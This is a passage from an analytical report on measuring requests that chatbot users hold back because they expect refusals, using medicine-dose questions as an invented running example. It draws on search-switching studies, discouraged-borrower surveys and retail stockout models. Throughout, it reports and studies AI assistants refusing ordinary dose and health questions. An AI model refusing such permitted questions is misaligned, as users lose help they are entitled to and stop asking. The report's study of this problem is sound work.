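The apps connected to OpenRouter may matter just as much. Fradkin found that apps often use several models, so a popular role-play app could move many tokens from one model to another by changing its default. Apps can also quickly change what a model is used for. For most of the period, programming often made up more than 80% of the use of xAI's models, but the shares of role-play, technology and academic work rose after some consumer apps began to offer an xAI model free in late November. Nothing in the study suggests that the model had begun to refuse less.

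Refusals probably explain some of the role-play on open-weight models, but these data can't show how much. OpenRouter could find out more by labelling refusals in the logs of users who share their data. Refusal would be a plausible cause of switching if users were more likely to send their next role-play prompt to an open-weight model after a closed model refused them than after it answered, and the two models cost about the same.

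### Do early users stay because a need was met?

*State of AI* also claims that people tend to stay with the first model that meets a particular need, which it calls the Glass Slipper effect. About 40% of the people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later, as were about 40% of those who began using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Later groups of new users were much less likely to stay.

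If the claim is right, an analyst could look for missing demand by finding groups of early users who stay unusually long. But the authors did not know what these people needed or whether they had tried other models first. Early users may stay because they are professional developers who have built a product around the model, and later ones may leave because they were only curious. The timing is also a problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was released in March, so people who started in June were among its first users only if the authors count a later version as a new model.

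Gemini 2.0 Flash is a counterexample to this use of retention. *State of AI* found no group of users who stayed with it for unusually long, yet it was among the most heavily used models, and Fradkin thought its release had greatly expanded the market. A model can therefore lose its first users and still attract requests that nobody was sending before. To test the claim directly, OpenRouter could check whether people who stay with a model had previously tried and abandoned the same task with older models.

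### What people type into search engines

A search engine returns results for almost any query, so its logs should contain many dose questions that people don't bring to a chatbot. Comparing a chatbot's logs with search logs is harder than comparing them with another chatbot's, because one search query doesn't correspond to one request. In *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025), a small study of Bing and Copilot, two participants pasted their whole assignment into Copilot. The same assignment might have taken several searches on Bing.

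Chatbots also run their own web searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that they often turn one prompt into several much shorter queries, with a median of two for Claude and four for Grok. If a search company includes these queries in its figures, one person's question to a chatbot may look like several people's searches.

People may also prefer search for some questions even if the chatbot would answer them. *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge* (2024) compared search engines with generative AI on 12 scenarios and concluded that search can give better results for facts and niche subjects, while AI is more efficient at putting together an overview. A dose is a fact that people can look up, so we should expect dose questions to be more common in search.

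Comparing doses with other simple facts removes some of this difference. In another invented example, a search engine receives 250 queries about doses for every 100 about cooking times, and a chatbot receives 125. People's general preference for looking up facts by search should affect both subjects, so it doesn't explain why the chatbot's ratio is half the search engine's. The cause must be more specific to medicines, such as refusals, privacy or distrust of the chatbot's medical answers.

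*Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) gave participants a search engine and a chatbot side by side. They typically moved from search to chat when the search results were unsatisfactory, but tended not to move from chat to search because of unsatisfactory answers. People disappointed by a chatbot may therefore not appear in search logs. This finding may not apply to refusals, since someone who gets no answer has more reason to try a search engine than someone who gets a mediocre one.

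These studies show how people use the two tools, but none counts topics in both a chatbot's logs and a search engine's. Outsiders would struggle to do so. *Market or Markets?* (2024) notes that studies of search logs have become rare because search engines stopped sharing them after an AOL release exposed people's identities. Microsoft and Google could make the comparison because each owns a search engine and a chatbot. With users' consent, they could also check whether people are more likely to search for a dose in the hour after the chatbot refuses than in the hour after it answers.

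### Why searchers switch engines

Research on how people move between competing search engines suggests how an analyst might interpret a request that turns up on another service. In *Why Searchers Switch*, Guo, White and colleagues (2011) asked people for their reasons at the moment they switched. The team built a browser add-on, SwitchWatch, which 216 Microsoft employees installed for about four weeks. It detected when someone moved between Google, Yahoo! and Bing during a search session and displayed a short questionnaire. The participants switched 1,004 times and gave reasons for 562 of those switches.

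| Reason for switching (Guo and colleagues) | All switches | Same query on both engines | Unrelated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the first engine | 26% | 50% | 5% |
| Wanted to check or find more | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| Returned to usual engine | 20% | 4% | 33% |
| Thought the second engine better for this task | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Did not mean to switch | 22% | 5% | 32% |
| Other | 13% | 9% | 18% |

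Only about a quarter of switches were due to dissatisfaction, but the share was half when people repeated the same query. This suggests that an analyst should not assume the chatbot has driven away every dose question that appears on a rival service. That explanation is much more likely if the same person has just asked the chatbot the same question, although some people will only be checking the answer.

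People's answers differed when they recalled their reasons later. White and Dumais (2009) had earlier surveyed 488 users for *Characterizing And Predicting Search Engine Switching Behavior*, and 57% of the reasons given involved dissatisfaction, frustration or the hope of better results. Dan and Davison also conclude, in *Measuring and Predicting Search Engine Users' Satisfaction*, that people mostly switch search engines because of poor results. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who look back may think mainly of the times they repeated a query. The two sets of answers are hard to compare directly because the options and the participants differed. SwitchWatch's users also worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing, and this may have influenced which engine they normally used.

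Neither kind of study captures a person who has already learned to go elsewhere. SwitchWatch recorded a switch only after someone had used the first engine in the same session. *Market or Markets?* cites White and Dumais's finding that only 4% of search sessions involved a switch between general search engines. Many requests could still be displaced when the switching rate is this low, because someone who always looks up doses on Google instead of asking the chatbot makes no switch.

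To find such people, researchers have to observe all the services they use over a longer period. *Modeling Long-Term Search Engine Usage* (White, Kapoor and Dumais, 2010) tracks the search engine use of more than ten thousand people for six months and relates it to their satisfaction. A similar panel for chatbots could identify people who bring recipes and emails to one assistant but take every question about medication doses to another service. This would reveal requests that never reached the assistant, including those from people it had never refused.

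Such a panel would have to record very private information. SwitchWatch did not record secure web pages, to protect its users, but a modern version would have to because chatbots run on them. People who want to keep their medicines private may be the least willing to join.

### Needs that every service handles badly

All these comparisons depend on some other service receiving the requests. If every chatbot refuses questions about a certain medicine, people may stop asking all of them. The shares will then match, and the formula will show no missing demand.

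The same problem makes the estimate too low when the other service is better but still poor. In the invented example, suppose users of the other service have also stopped sending half of their dose questions. Without that loss, the service's share after reweighting would have been about 5.8% rather than 3%. This assistant would then be missing about 45,900 questions instead of 15,460.

Search data fill part of this gap, because people can search for things that chatbots refuse to discuss. But search engines can't answer every question either. Someone with kidney disease who takes four medicines may want to know whether a painkiller is safe with that combination. If chatbots refuse to answer and search results give only general warnings, she may stop asking either. Her need will then be missing from every log, and an analyst can learn of it only from her or from someone she asks in person,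 such as her pharmacist.

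## Ask people what they no longer ask the chatbot

An analyst who surveys people can start with their needs instead of their requests. The woman with kidney disease can report that she wondered about a painkiller last week and explain why she asked nobody. Her report may be wrong, because people forget, guess and hide things, so the analyst must word the questions and choose respondents carefully.

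### People who don't apply for loans

Bank records have a similar gap. They include people who were refused a loan, but not those who didn't apply because they expected a refusal. Economists call the second group discouraged borrowers, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has counted them every four months since 2013.

The New York Fed's *2015 SCE Credit Access survey questionnaire* first asks people about their existing debts, then asks which of seven kinds of application they made in the past twelve months, such as for a car loan or a higher credit card limit. Those who made none choose one or more reasons from a list. The first is "I was satisfied with my current financial situation, and had no additional need". The next three are that applying takes too long, that interest rates were too high, and that the person didn't know how to apply. The last is "I did not think I would get approved",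 and anyone who ticks it is then asked which kinds of credit they needed.

*Introducing the SCE Credit Access Survey* (Liberty Street Economics, 2014), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, calls the needs of discouraged borrowers latent demand. In the survey's first year, about 7% of people were discouraged and never applied, while about 11% applied and were rejected, a ratio of roughly two to three. The discouraged share has since stayed in the same range. Tanzi (2025), in *Americans see growing risk they'll get turned down for loans*, reported 8.5% early that year, and EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward, per New York Fed Data* (2025) gives 8% for October.

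These percentages are less exact than they look. The New York Fed's *Interactive Chart Guide for SCE Credit Access Survey* defines people as discouraged if they applied for no credit and gave doubt about approval as a reason. They could also have ticked "no additional need" or later answered that they had needed none of the seven kinds of credit.

The classification also leaves out people who applied for one kind of credit but held back from another, such as someone who got a credit card but didn't dare apply for a mortgage. The same rule would miss chatbot users who stop asking about doses but still ask for recipes. The New York Fed asks applicants about other credit they needed but did not seek "because you thought you would not get approved", but it leaves their answers out of the published share.

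This omission can be large. In a separate survey covering 2013, the Federal Reserve found that just under a third of American adults had applied for credit in the past year. Another 15% had put off applying altogether because they expected a denial. Among those who did apply, 26% had also put off a different application for the same reason, or about 8% of all adults. A count limited to people who applied for nothing would have missed about a third of those who held back. The 15% is twice the New York Fed's figure for nearly the same period. The two surveys differed in their samples and wording, and either could explain the gap, so an analyst shouldn't treat the percentage from one survey as precise.

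In 2014, the Federal Reserve found that 32% of applicants had been denied credit or received less than they wanted, and 18.7% had put off another application. Only 35% had at least one of these experiences, so most applicants who held back had also been denied or received less than they wanted that year. Refusals may have discouraged them, but the figures don't show which came first. People with poor credit would also be more likely to have both experiences.

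People can expect a much higher refusal rate than the real one. In October 2014, people who thought they might apply for a car loan put their chance of rejection at 28% on average, while the rejection rate over the previous year had stayed between 6% and 10%. Liberty Street Economics points out that these people weren't necessarily too pessimistic, because those who expected approval may have been more likely to apply. Similarly, a chatbot could refuse few of the dose questions it receives even if many of the people who stay away are right to expect a refusal.

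A fall in the rejection rate is easier to interpret if we also know how many people applied. The New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) put the rejection rate at 16.1% in June 2026, down from 23.1% a year earlier, while the share of people applying reached its highest level since October 2021. If the rate had fallen because discouraged people stopped applying, we would expect fewer people to apply.

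Discouraged borrowers are also concentrated in certain groups. PYMNTS's *Credit Crunch Crushes Dreams* (2024) reported that 22.8% of people with low credit scores were discouraged in October 2024, compared with 6.6% of all respondents. The figure for people with low scores was 14.7% four months earlier, and a jump that large may partly reflect a small sample. If people who avoid asking a chatbot are similarly concentrated among those who take several medicines, a small general survey will include too few people in that group to measure the problem.

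*Borrowing constraints and the Survey of Consumer Finances* criticises researchers who class every successful loan applicant as unconstrained, because applicants who expect a limit may ask for less than they want. Chatbot users do something similar when they send a milder question than the one they have. An analyst should therefore ask even people who used the chatbot what they wanted to know.

### Ask about the need first

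The New York Fed asks people whether they applied before it asks about their reasons or needs. In a chatbot survey, it is better to ask about the need first. Most people didn't ask a chatbot about medicines last month, and many of them had no reason to. If the first question is why they didn't ask, some will give an opinion about chatbots instead of describing something that happened.

An analyst could use these questions:

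1. "In the past month, did you wonder how much of a medicine to take, or when to take it?"
2. "The last time this happened, where did you look for an answer, or whom did you ask?" The options include the assistant, a search engine, a pharmacist, the leaflet and nowhere.
3. For people who didn't use the assistant: "Why didn't you ask it?" They answer in their own words first and then choose from a list.
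4. "If you had been sure of a good answer, would you have asked it?"

The first question doesn't mention chatbots, and the word "refuse" first appears in the third question's list of reasons. That list should separate "I expected it to refuse" from "I expected a wrong or useless answer", because the company would fix refusals and capability gaps differently. It should also include ordinary reasons, such as having the leaflet at hand or not thinking of the assistant.

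In the running example, which is invented, 200 people had a dose question last month, and 80 of them asked the assistant. Of the other 120, 45 did not ask because they expected a refusal or a bad answer, and 75 had other reasons. The 45 are 22.5% of everyone who had a dose question, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 28%.

The 45 people also equal 56% of the number who asked. If both groups had the same number of dose questions per person, and the 45 had brought all of theirs, the assistant would have received 56% more dose questions. This ratio is much less certain than the 22.5%, with an interval from about 38% to 80%, because both of its numbers come from a small sample. The analyst may also need to contact many more than 200 people to find 200 with a recent dose question. If one person in five had such a question, the survey needs 1,000 respondents.

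The fourth question is needed because a displaced request counts as missing only if the person would have preferred a competent assistant. Suppose 12 of the 45 would have asked their pharmacist anyway. That leaves 33 people, which is 16.5% of those with the need and equal to 41% of the number who asked the chatbot.

The 80 people who asked a dose question may have held back others, as many credit applicants held back other applications. If 16 of them did so because they expected a refusal, 61 of the 200 people (30.5%) held back at least one question, before adjusting for those who preferred a pharmacist. The analyst can find these people by asking everyone whether they held back a question on another occasion that month.

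### No need or expected failure?

Published surveys of people who don't use chatbots are less useful for this purpose, because the researchers asked about general reasons rather than a particular need. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. The 51% who said they never use chatbots then rated five possible reasons.

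| Reason for never using chatbots (Gottfried and colleagues) | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

Of these reasons, lack of interest is closest to having no need, and distrust of accuracy is closest to expecting the chatbot to fail. Counting the 76% of non-users who distrust chatbots' accuracy as missing demand would be a mistake, because 83% cited lack of interest, so at least 59% gave both reasons. At most 17% could have cited accuracy without also citing lack of interest.

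But the 17% isn't a firm upper limit on missing demand either. Someone may have lost interest because she thinks chatbots make things up, and might become interested if she found a reliable one. Gottfried and colleagues also didn't offer expected refusal as a reason. They asked only people who never use chatbots, so they missed anyone who has stopped asking about medicines but still uses a chatbot for emails.

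The form of the question can change which reason comes first. *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026) describes a survey by Inflection AI, a chatbot company, of about 100 American adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week. They first explained why in their own words, and by far the most common answer was that they had no use for one. On a later screen, the same people saw 25 possible reasons and ticked an average of 6.2. Environmental impact came first, at 62%, although only about 7% had mentioned it unprompted. Half ticked concerns about data and privacy, which almost nobody had volunteered.

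Kaye concludes that the checklist measures what people will agree with rather than what kept them away that week, and that concern about the environment stands in for a broader distrust of AI companies. The first conclusion is more convincing than the second, which nobody tested. But a list can also remind people of a real reason they forgot to write down. No option near the top of the list closely matched having no use for chatbots, so the two rankings may differ partly because of the options Inflection offered.

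The sample is small, with a margin of error close to 10 points, but a 55-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. In a survey about doses, some people would probably tick "I expected it to refuse" because it sounds reasonable. The analyst can report the share who volunteered that reason as a low estimate and the share who ticked it as a high one. About one in ten of Inflection's "non-users" mentioned that they used chatbots now and then, so a week without a chatbot doesn't mean someone has given up on them.

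### What people did after a refusal

Interviews can uncover reactions that a questionnaire doesn't list. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines refusals in conversations about mental health. The researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who used chatbots for support and 21 professionals such as therapists and psychiatrists. Thirteen of the users had encountered a refusal. The researchers then interviewed 16 people, only six of them users. Their definition of refusal is broader than this report's because it includes replies that steer the user towards another topic.

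One user became angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that the advice was right. Another accepted that the chatbot's response was meant to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. A third switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and got some guidance there, though not in the depth they wanted. Tang and colleagues mention that some users abandon a system, but they describe only the move to Gemini in detail. They don't describe anyone who gave up on chatbots altogether.

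One switch among six users can't show how common switching is. People who volunteer for a study of chatbots and mental health also probably still care about chatbots. Someone who stopped using a chatbot after one refusal a year ago has little reason to sign up.

The interviews are more useful for understanding how a refusal might lead to withdrawal. One man told a chatbot that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt it was on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he had shared. A user who feels this way might avoid other personal subjects, although the researchers did not measure whether this man did. A mental health professional described a similar reaction. When she has to report that a client may be in danger, some clients decide not to tell her anything in future.

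*Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an older collection, shows how to connect users' opinions with particular replies. In it, 107 people contributed 307 conversations with an early version of ChatGPT and identified 511 unsatisfactory answers. They chose from seven kinds of dissatisfaction, including refusal, and described the experience from memory. Users most often complained that ChatGPT had misunderstood what they wanted, and rated inaccurate answers as the most serious problem.

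Many users in Kim and colleagues' study did nothing about a bad answer. When they did try something, such as rewording the request, 72% of the problems remained unresolved. These numbers are out of date, because today's models fail less often and in different ways. The design is still valuable because the users judged the replies themselves, whereas Potts and Sudhof used AI models for this. But Kim and colleagues studied what users tried next within past conversations, and didn't ask which requests people had since stopped making.

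### Errors in what people report

Small needs are especially hard to remember. People tend to remember applying for a mortgage, but they may forget by the weekend that they wondered on Tuesday whether to take a second tablet. A month is therefore a long time to ask about, and a year, as in the credit surveys, would be far too long. People also remember dramatic events better than dull ones. When people recalled why they had switched search engines, they blamed dissatisfaction much more often than those whom Guo and colleagues asked as they switched. A survey could overstate the role of refusals in the same way, because an annoying refusal is easier to remember than using a leaflet that happened to be on the table.

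People can also be wrong about what they would do, which affects the fourth question. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people. In one, the first group said whether they would prefer to do each of several short tasks alone or with AI, and the second group did the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, while the second used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. For five of the tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of the first group said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group did.

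If people misjudge their dose questions in the same way, some who say they would not have asked a better assistant are wrong, and the survey will understate missing demand. But Yu and colleagues compared separate groups, so they can't show that any individual predicted wrongly. They also asked the first group what they would prefer, which isn't quite a prediction. The second group had a chatbot in front of them, while someone at home has to think of opening one.

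An analyst shouldn't just multiply survey answers by 47/33. Actual use was 1.9 times stated use on the easier tasks and 1.2 times on the harder ones, and nobody has measured the ratio for questions about medicines. Some people will also overstate how much they would use a better product, because saying so doesn't commit them to using it. The surest check is to see what the same people do after the assistant improves.

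Shame can keep people from admitting a need at all. A man who wants to know whether he can take a sleeping pill after several drinks may answer "no" to the first question, and then neither the survey nor the log records his need. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who found it easier to be honest with a model than with a person, which suggests that a written, anonymous survey would work better than a phone call. It would be better still if someone other than the chatbot's owner ran it.

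For very sensitive needs, the analyst can use a method called randomised response. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but the analyst can still estimate the true share:

share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

In an invented example, 560 of 1,000 people answer "yes" when asked whether they avoided asking the assistant about mixing medicine and alcohol because they expected a refusal. The estimated share who did is (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 12%. The coin adds noise, which raises the margin of error to about 6 points, compared with 2 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. Reducing it to 2 points would take about nine times as many people. The coin is worth using only if many people would lie in reply to a direct question.

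The choice of whom to survey can matter as much as the wording. The easiest people for a company to reach are its current users, but those who left may be the most discouraged. In another invented example, 22.5% of current users with a dose question held it back because they expected failure, and so did 40% of former users. If former users are a quarter of everyone with such a question, the combined share is

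0.75 × 22.5% + 0.25 × 40% = 26.9%

The company can draw its sample from everyone who had an account a year ago, then give extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply. That still leaves out people who heard a rumour and so never opened an account. To reach them, the analyst needs a sample of the general public, like the ones Pew and the New York Fed use.

### Ask sooner

To rely less on memory, an analyst can ask people to keep a diary. Each evening for two weeks, they record any questions that came up, where they took them and why. This can capture a five-minute need that the person would have forgotten within a month. The diary should cover several everyday subjects, such as cooking, travel and money, so that participants don't realise the analyst is interested in medicines.

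Keeping a diary is tedious, and people who drop out may have different needs from those who finish. The diary may also change what people do, since someone who has to write every evening that she didn't ask the chatbot may start asking it. With the participants' consent, the company can test for this by comparing their logged requests before and during the diary with those of similar users who aren't keeping one.

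When users seem to have abandoned a conversation, for example by going silent after a refusal, the company could also briefly ask them whether they got what they needed and what they plan to do next. Users would still remember the details, and their answers would help distinguish those who left satisfied from those who gave up or went elsewhere. But this method reaches only people who have just made a request.

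Many users will also close the window before they see the question. In an invented example, the question follows 1,000 abandoned conversations, 100 people reply, and 60 of them say they will look elsewhere. That is 60% of those who replied, but the share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 900 looked elsewhere, to 96%, if all of them did. The company could narrow this range by contacting a random sample of the users who didn't reply the next day and making a real effort to get their answers.

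An analyst who can collect only a few diaries can use them to estimate how much a larger survey misses. A random half of the participants keep a diary for two weeks, and the other half only answer the survey at the end. In an invented example, the diaries contain 30 held-back dose questions per 100 people, while people in the other half recall 20 per 100. The survey appears to capture about two thirds as many questions as the diaries. Keeping a diary may have widened the gap by making people notice questions they would otherwise have ignored, so the analyst should report both numbers rather than treat the diary count as the truth.

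## Combine the evidence into one estimate

We now have three estimates of the invented assistant's missing dose questions. As a share of the dose questions it receives, they are 59% from a change in the model, 56% from a survey and 103% from a comparison with another service. Retail researchers have worked on a similar problem since at least the 1990s, and some of their methods can help combine these estimates.

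### When a shop sells out

Once a product sells out, sales understate demand. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, give the example of strawberries that run out at 11 a.m. after 100 sales, although customers would have bought 200 that day. They published hourly sales and stock records from 898 stores in China. Fewer than 2% of products were out of stock after the morning delivery, but 26% were by 8 p.m. When they trained a forecasting model on the raw sales, its forecasts were 7.4% too low overall and 11.5% too low for the best-selling products.

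Statisticians can correct for this with a Tobit-type model, which treats sold-out days differently from other days. Suppose a shop bakes ten loaves every morning and sells six on Monday, eight on Tuesday and all ten on Wednesday (these figures are invented). On Monday and Tuesday, sales equal demand. On Wednesday, the shop knows only that customers wanted at least ten. The likelihood, which is the probability of this record for a given average demand, is therefore

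likelihood = P(demand = 6) × P(demand = 8) × P(demand ≥ 10)

The analyst looks for the average demand that makes this product largest. If demand follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts, the answer is about 8.6 loaves a day. Average sales were only 8. Leaving out the sold-out day would give 7, which is even further off, because shops tend to sell out on their busiest days. (The standard Tobit model assumes a bell curve instead, and the days with stock left contribute a density rather than a probability.)

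The correction depends on the assumed distribution. The sales record doesn't show whether customers wanted 11 loaves on Wednesday or 30, so the analyst uses that distribution to estimate how likely each number is.

More data won't remove the error if the model leaves out the effect of products selling out. Wang, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*, simulated shops with ten products, about a quarter of which sold out in each period. When the model left out stockouts, its estimates of how attractive the products were were off by about 14%, with either 200 or 500 periods of data. When the model included stockouts, the error was 5% with 200 periods and 3% with 500. A chatbot company with billions of logged conversations could likewise get a very precise estimate that is wrong.

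### Customers who buy something else or leave

A customer who wanted a loaf may buy rolls instead if the loaves have sold out, so the shop's records understate the demand for loaves and overstate the demand for rolls. Chatbot logs can contain the same error when users who expect a refusal ask a general question about painkillers instead of the question they wanted to ask.

Letham, Letham and Rudin (2015), in *Bayesian Inference of Arrival Rate and Substitution Behavior from Sales Transaction Data*, model both the customers who switch to another item when their favourite is sold out and those who leave. In one version of their model, customers arrive at a rate that varies over the day, and each buys her favourite item if it is in stock. If it isn't, she picks a second choice with some fixed probability and otherwise leaves. She also leaves if her second choice has sold out. In another version,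 each type of customer has a ranked list and buys the first available item on it. The researchers then estimate which arrival rates and preferences best explain the recorded purchase times.

They applied the model to 151 days of sales records from a café at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covering 4,084 purchases of three kinds of cookie. Using the ranked lists, they estimated that the café would have sold 791 more oatmeal, 707 more double chocolate and 1,535 more chocolate chip cookies if it had never run out. The total of 3,033 is 74% of the number it actually sold.

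That figure depends heavily on an assumption about stock. The café recorded purchases but not how many cookies were left, so Letham and colleagues treated each kind as sold out from its last recorded purchase until closing. They thought this might be reasonable because the café meant to run out by the end of the day. But if the last recorded oatmeal cookie sold at 4 p.m. and six were still on the tray at closing, the model would count three hours of low demand as lost sales. An analyst would make the same kind of mistake by assuming that every user who stops sending requests is avoiding a refusal.

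Letham and colleagues also tested the model by fitting it to the first 120 days and predicting how many cookies the café would sell on the other 31, given which kinds were in stock. The predictions were close to the actual sales, while those of a simpler model with a constant arrival rate were poor. This is good evidence that the model described the café's recorded sales. It's weaker evidence for the 3,033 lost sales, because they used the same rule to decide which cookies had sold out on the test days.

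Sales records have another limit. Wang, Jiang and Chen prove that if a shop sells one product, an analyst can't separate the number of visitors from the chance that each one buys using only sales and stock records. If the shop sells 100 loaves on an average day without running out, it may have had 1,000 visitors with a 10% chance of buying or 200 with a 50% chance. If the shop sells two or more products, the analyst can separate the two numbers by looking at how sales shift when one product sells out, provided that the model of how visitors choose is right.

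The number of dose questions in a log is the number of times users need to know about a dose multiplied by the probability that they ask the assistant when they do. Both factors are unknown, and the missing demand depends on both.

### When past sales set future supply

Ignoring unmet demand can increase it. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes an airline that uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers. Some customers would pay the full fare but take a cheap ticket when one is available. If the airline releases more cheap seats, it sells fewer full-fare tickets, concludes that demand for them has fallen, and reserves even fewer seats on the next flight.

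In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated this for a plane with 100 seats and a cheap fare at 70% of the full one. Reserving 95 seats would have earned the most. A manager who wrongly believed that no customer was flexible would have reserved 70. When the manager kept revising the number using sales from each flight, it fell to the worst possible level, which earned less than ignoring the data and staying at 70 would have.

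The airline can fall into this spiral even if it sees every customer who asks for a full-fare ticket after the plane is full. Its mistake is to assume that what customers ask for doesn't depend on what it offered them. An analyst makes the same mistake if they count every refusal in a chatbot's log but assume that past refusals don't change what people ask.

In *Censored Data Forecasting*, Pedregal and Trapero (2024) simulated a shop that set each day's stock using forecasts from its own sales, aiming to have enough on 80% of days. Over a year, it had enough on 50.9% of days when the forecasts ignored lost sales, and on 75.1% when they came from a Tobit model, which accounts for lost sales. Pedregal and Trapero concede that a real manager would step in before things got that bad. But a manager can see an empty shelf, while a chatbot company that gave dose questions less attention because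 users asked fewer of them might have no such warning.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Retail models are usually based on a record of when each product was available and on the assumption that demand returns to normal once the product is restocked. That assumption can be too optimistic even in retail. Anderson, Fitzsimons and Simester (2006), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Costs of Stockouts*, followed 22,921 customers of a mail-order catalogue for 13 months and found that those who had asked for an unavailable item ordered less later. *Multiyear Impact of Backorder Delays*, a study of customers who had to wait for an item, found a 2.2% drop in orders over the following year.

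According to the study of delays, a retailer's best customers are the most likely to experience a delay. Simply comparing delayed customers with everyone else could therefore make delays look harmless, or even good for business. Heavy users of a chatbot will likewise run into more refusals than people who seldom use it, so an analyst who compares refused users with everyone else may find that refused users ask more questions.

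A shop that has run out of bread usually has no record of the customers who then leave, while a chatbot's log includes the question it refused but not the later ones the user decides not to ask. The analyst also can't simply fit a Tobit model to the weekly counts, because the number of dose questions has no known limit, whereas bread sales were limited to the ten loaves.

A chatbot also has no clear equivalent of being sold out. An assistant that refuses 40% of questions about doses answers some people and not others, so each user has to guess whether it will answer. Users also may not notice when a chatbot improves, whereas shoppers can see when a shelf has been restocked.

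The retail practice of stating how records were produced is still useful. *Joint Estimation of Discrete Choice Model and Arrival Rate* (Shao and Kleywegt, 2020) distinguishes records of purchases alone from records that also include people who leave without buying, as an online shop's browsing history can. Chatbot logs resemble the purchase-only records because they leave out people who decide not to ask.

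### Why reweighting can't recover every request

An analyst might try to account for the missing requests by giving more weight to requests from people who seldom ask. If people in some group send only one in ten of their dose questions, each one they send can be counted as ten. For example, if 1,000 people in that group each have one dose question, they send about 100, which the weighting scales back up to about 1,000.

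| Chance of asking the assistant (invented) | People | Questions in the log | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | | 900 |

The weights account for everyone who has some chance of asking, but not for the 100 people who never ask. Their weight would be 1 divided by 0, and the log would contain none of their questions even with ten times as much data.

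A very small chance of asking is also a problem, because the weights become very large. If each of the last 100 people had a 1% chance of asking, there would be about a 37% chance that the log contained none of their questions, in which case the estimate for this group would still be 0.

The analyst also has to learn the weights from a source outside the log. When Kireyev weighted conversations to measure the effect of refusals, the log contained both refused and answered prompts, so he could estimate the chance of each. A log contains no unsent questions, so the analyst can't use it to estimate what share of questions people send.

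If users once asked about doses and then stopped, their earlier requests can inform the estimate. For those who never asked, the analyst could assume that they have as many dose questions as similar people who do ask. That assumption may be sensible, but reweighting can't test it because these people are missing from the data. To learn about them, the analyst has to ask them directly, look at another service they use, or give them a reason to start asking the chatbot about doses.

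### Put the three estimates on the same basis

The invented estimates of 59%, 56% and 103% come from methods that can reach these people, but they don't all measure the same thing. Suppose the 59% comes from the one trial country where the company has changed its rule on medicines. The survey and the comparison cover the other countries, where the old rule still applies and users send 15,000 dose questions a week.

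| Estimate (invented) | Whose questions it covers | What it leaves out | What it may wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version change, 59% | People active in the trial country in the month before the change | Questions from users who hadn't heard about the change | Questions from people trying out the new version |
| Survey, 56% | Current users who had a dose question last month | Questions held back by people who asked a different one | Questions that people would have taken to a pharmacist anyway |
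| Other service, 103% | People who send the assistant requests of any kind | Questions that both services have lost | Differences due to habit or privacy, and an extra count of questions that moved to the other service |

The three estimates average 73%, but that figure doesn't describe any particular group or loss, and the errors may not cancel out. If the comparison with the other service is too high because people prefer that service for health questions, averaging it with two lower figures only hides part of the error.

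Giving more weight to the more precise estimates, as researchers often do when they combine medical trials, would be worse here. The comparison uses a million requests and the survey only 200 people, so the comparison would get most of the weight even though it may well have the largest bias. Adding the estimates together is also wrong, because a user who held back a question last month could appear in both the survey and the comparison.

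The analyst should first choose what to estimate. Suppose it is the number of extra dose questions that current users in the other countries would send each week if they knew the assistant answered such questions well. Each figure then needs some adjustment.

The version change understates this number if some users never heard about it. When the company told a random half of the users in the trial country about the change, those users sent 105% more dose questions than expected. Some of them may have asked only because of the notice, so the true figure could be anywhere from 59% to 105%. Using either number for the other countries also assumes that their users resemble those in the trial.

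In the survey, 33 people held back their question and would have brought it to a better assistant. Another 16 asked one question but held back a different one, for a total of 49 people, equal to 61% of the 80 who asked. This estimate assumes that each of the 49 held back as many questions as the average asker sent, and that none of the 16 would have preferred a pharmacist.

The 103% from the other service is right only if none of the missing questions went there. If all of them did, and the two services are the same size, the true figure is 52%.

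Before these adjustments, the version change and the survey gave similar estimates, 59% and 56%, partly because each left something out. With a notice to users, the version change gives 105%, while the adjusted survey gives 61%. The analyst should check that two estimates measure the same thing even when they agree.

The analyst can now report a range from 52% to 105%. In this example, the statement might read:

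Users in these countries send 15,000 dose questions a week. If the assistant answered these questions well and users knew it, we estimate they would send another 7,700 to 15,700 a week. For the lower figure, we assume that all the missing questions went to one other service of the same size. For the higher figure, we assume that users who were told about the change asked only questions they already had, and that users elsewhere would respond the same way. Neither figure includes questions from people who have left or never joined.

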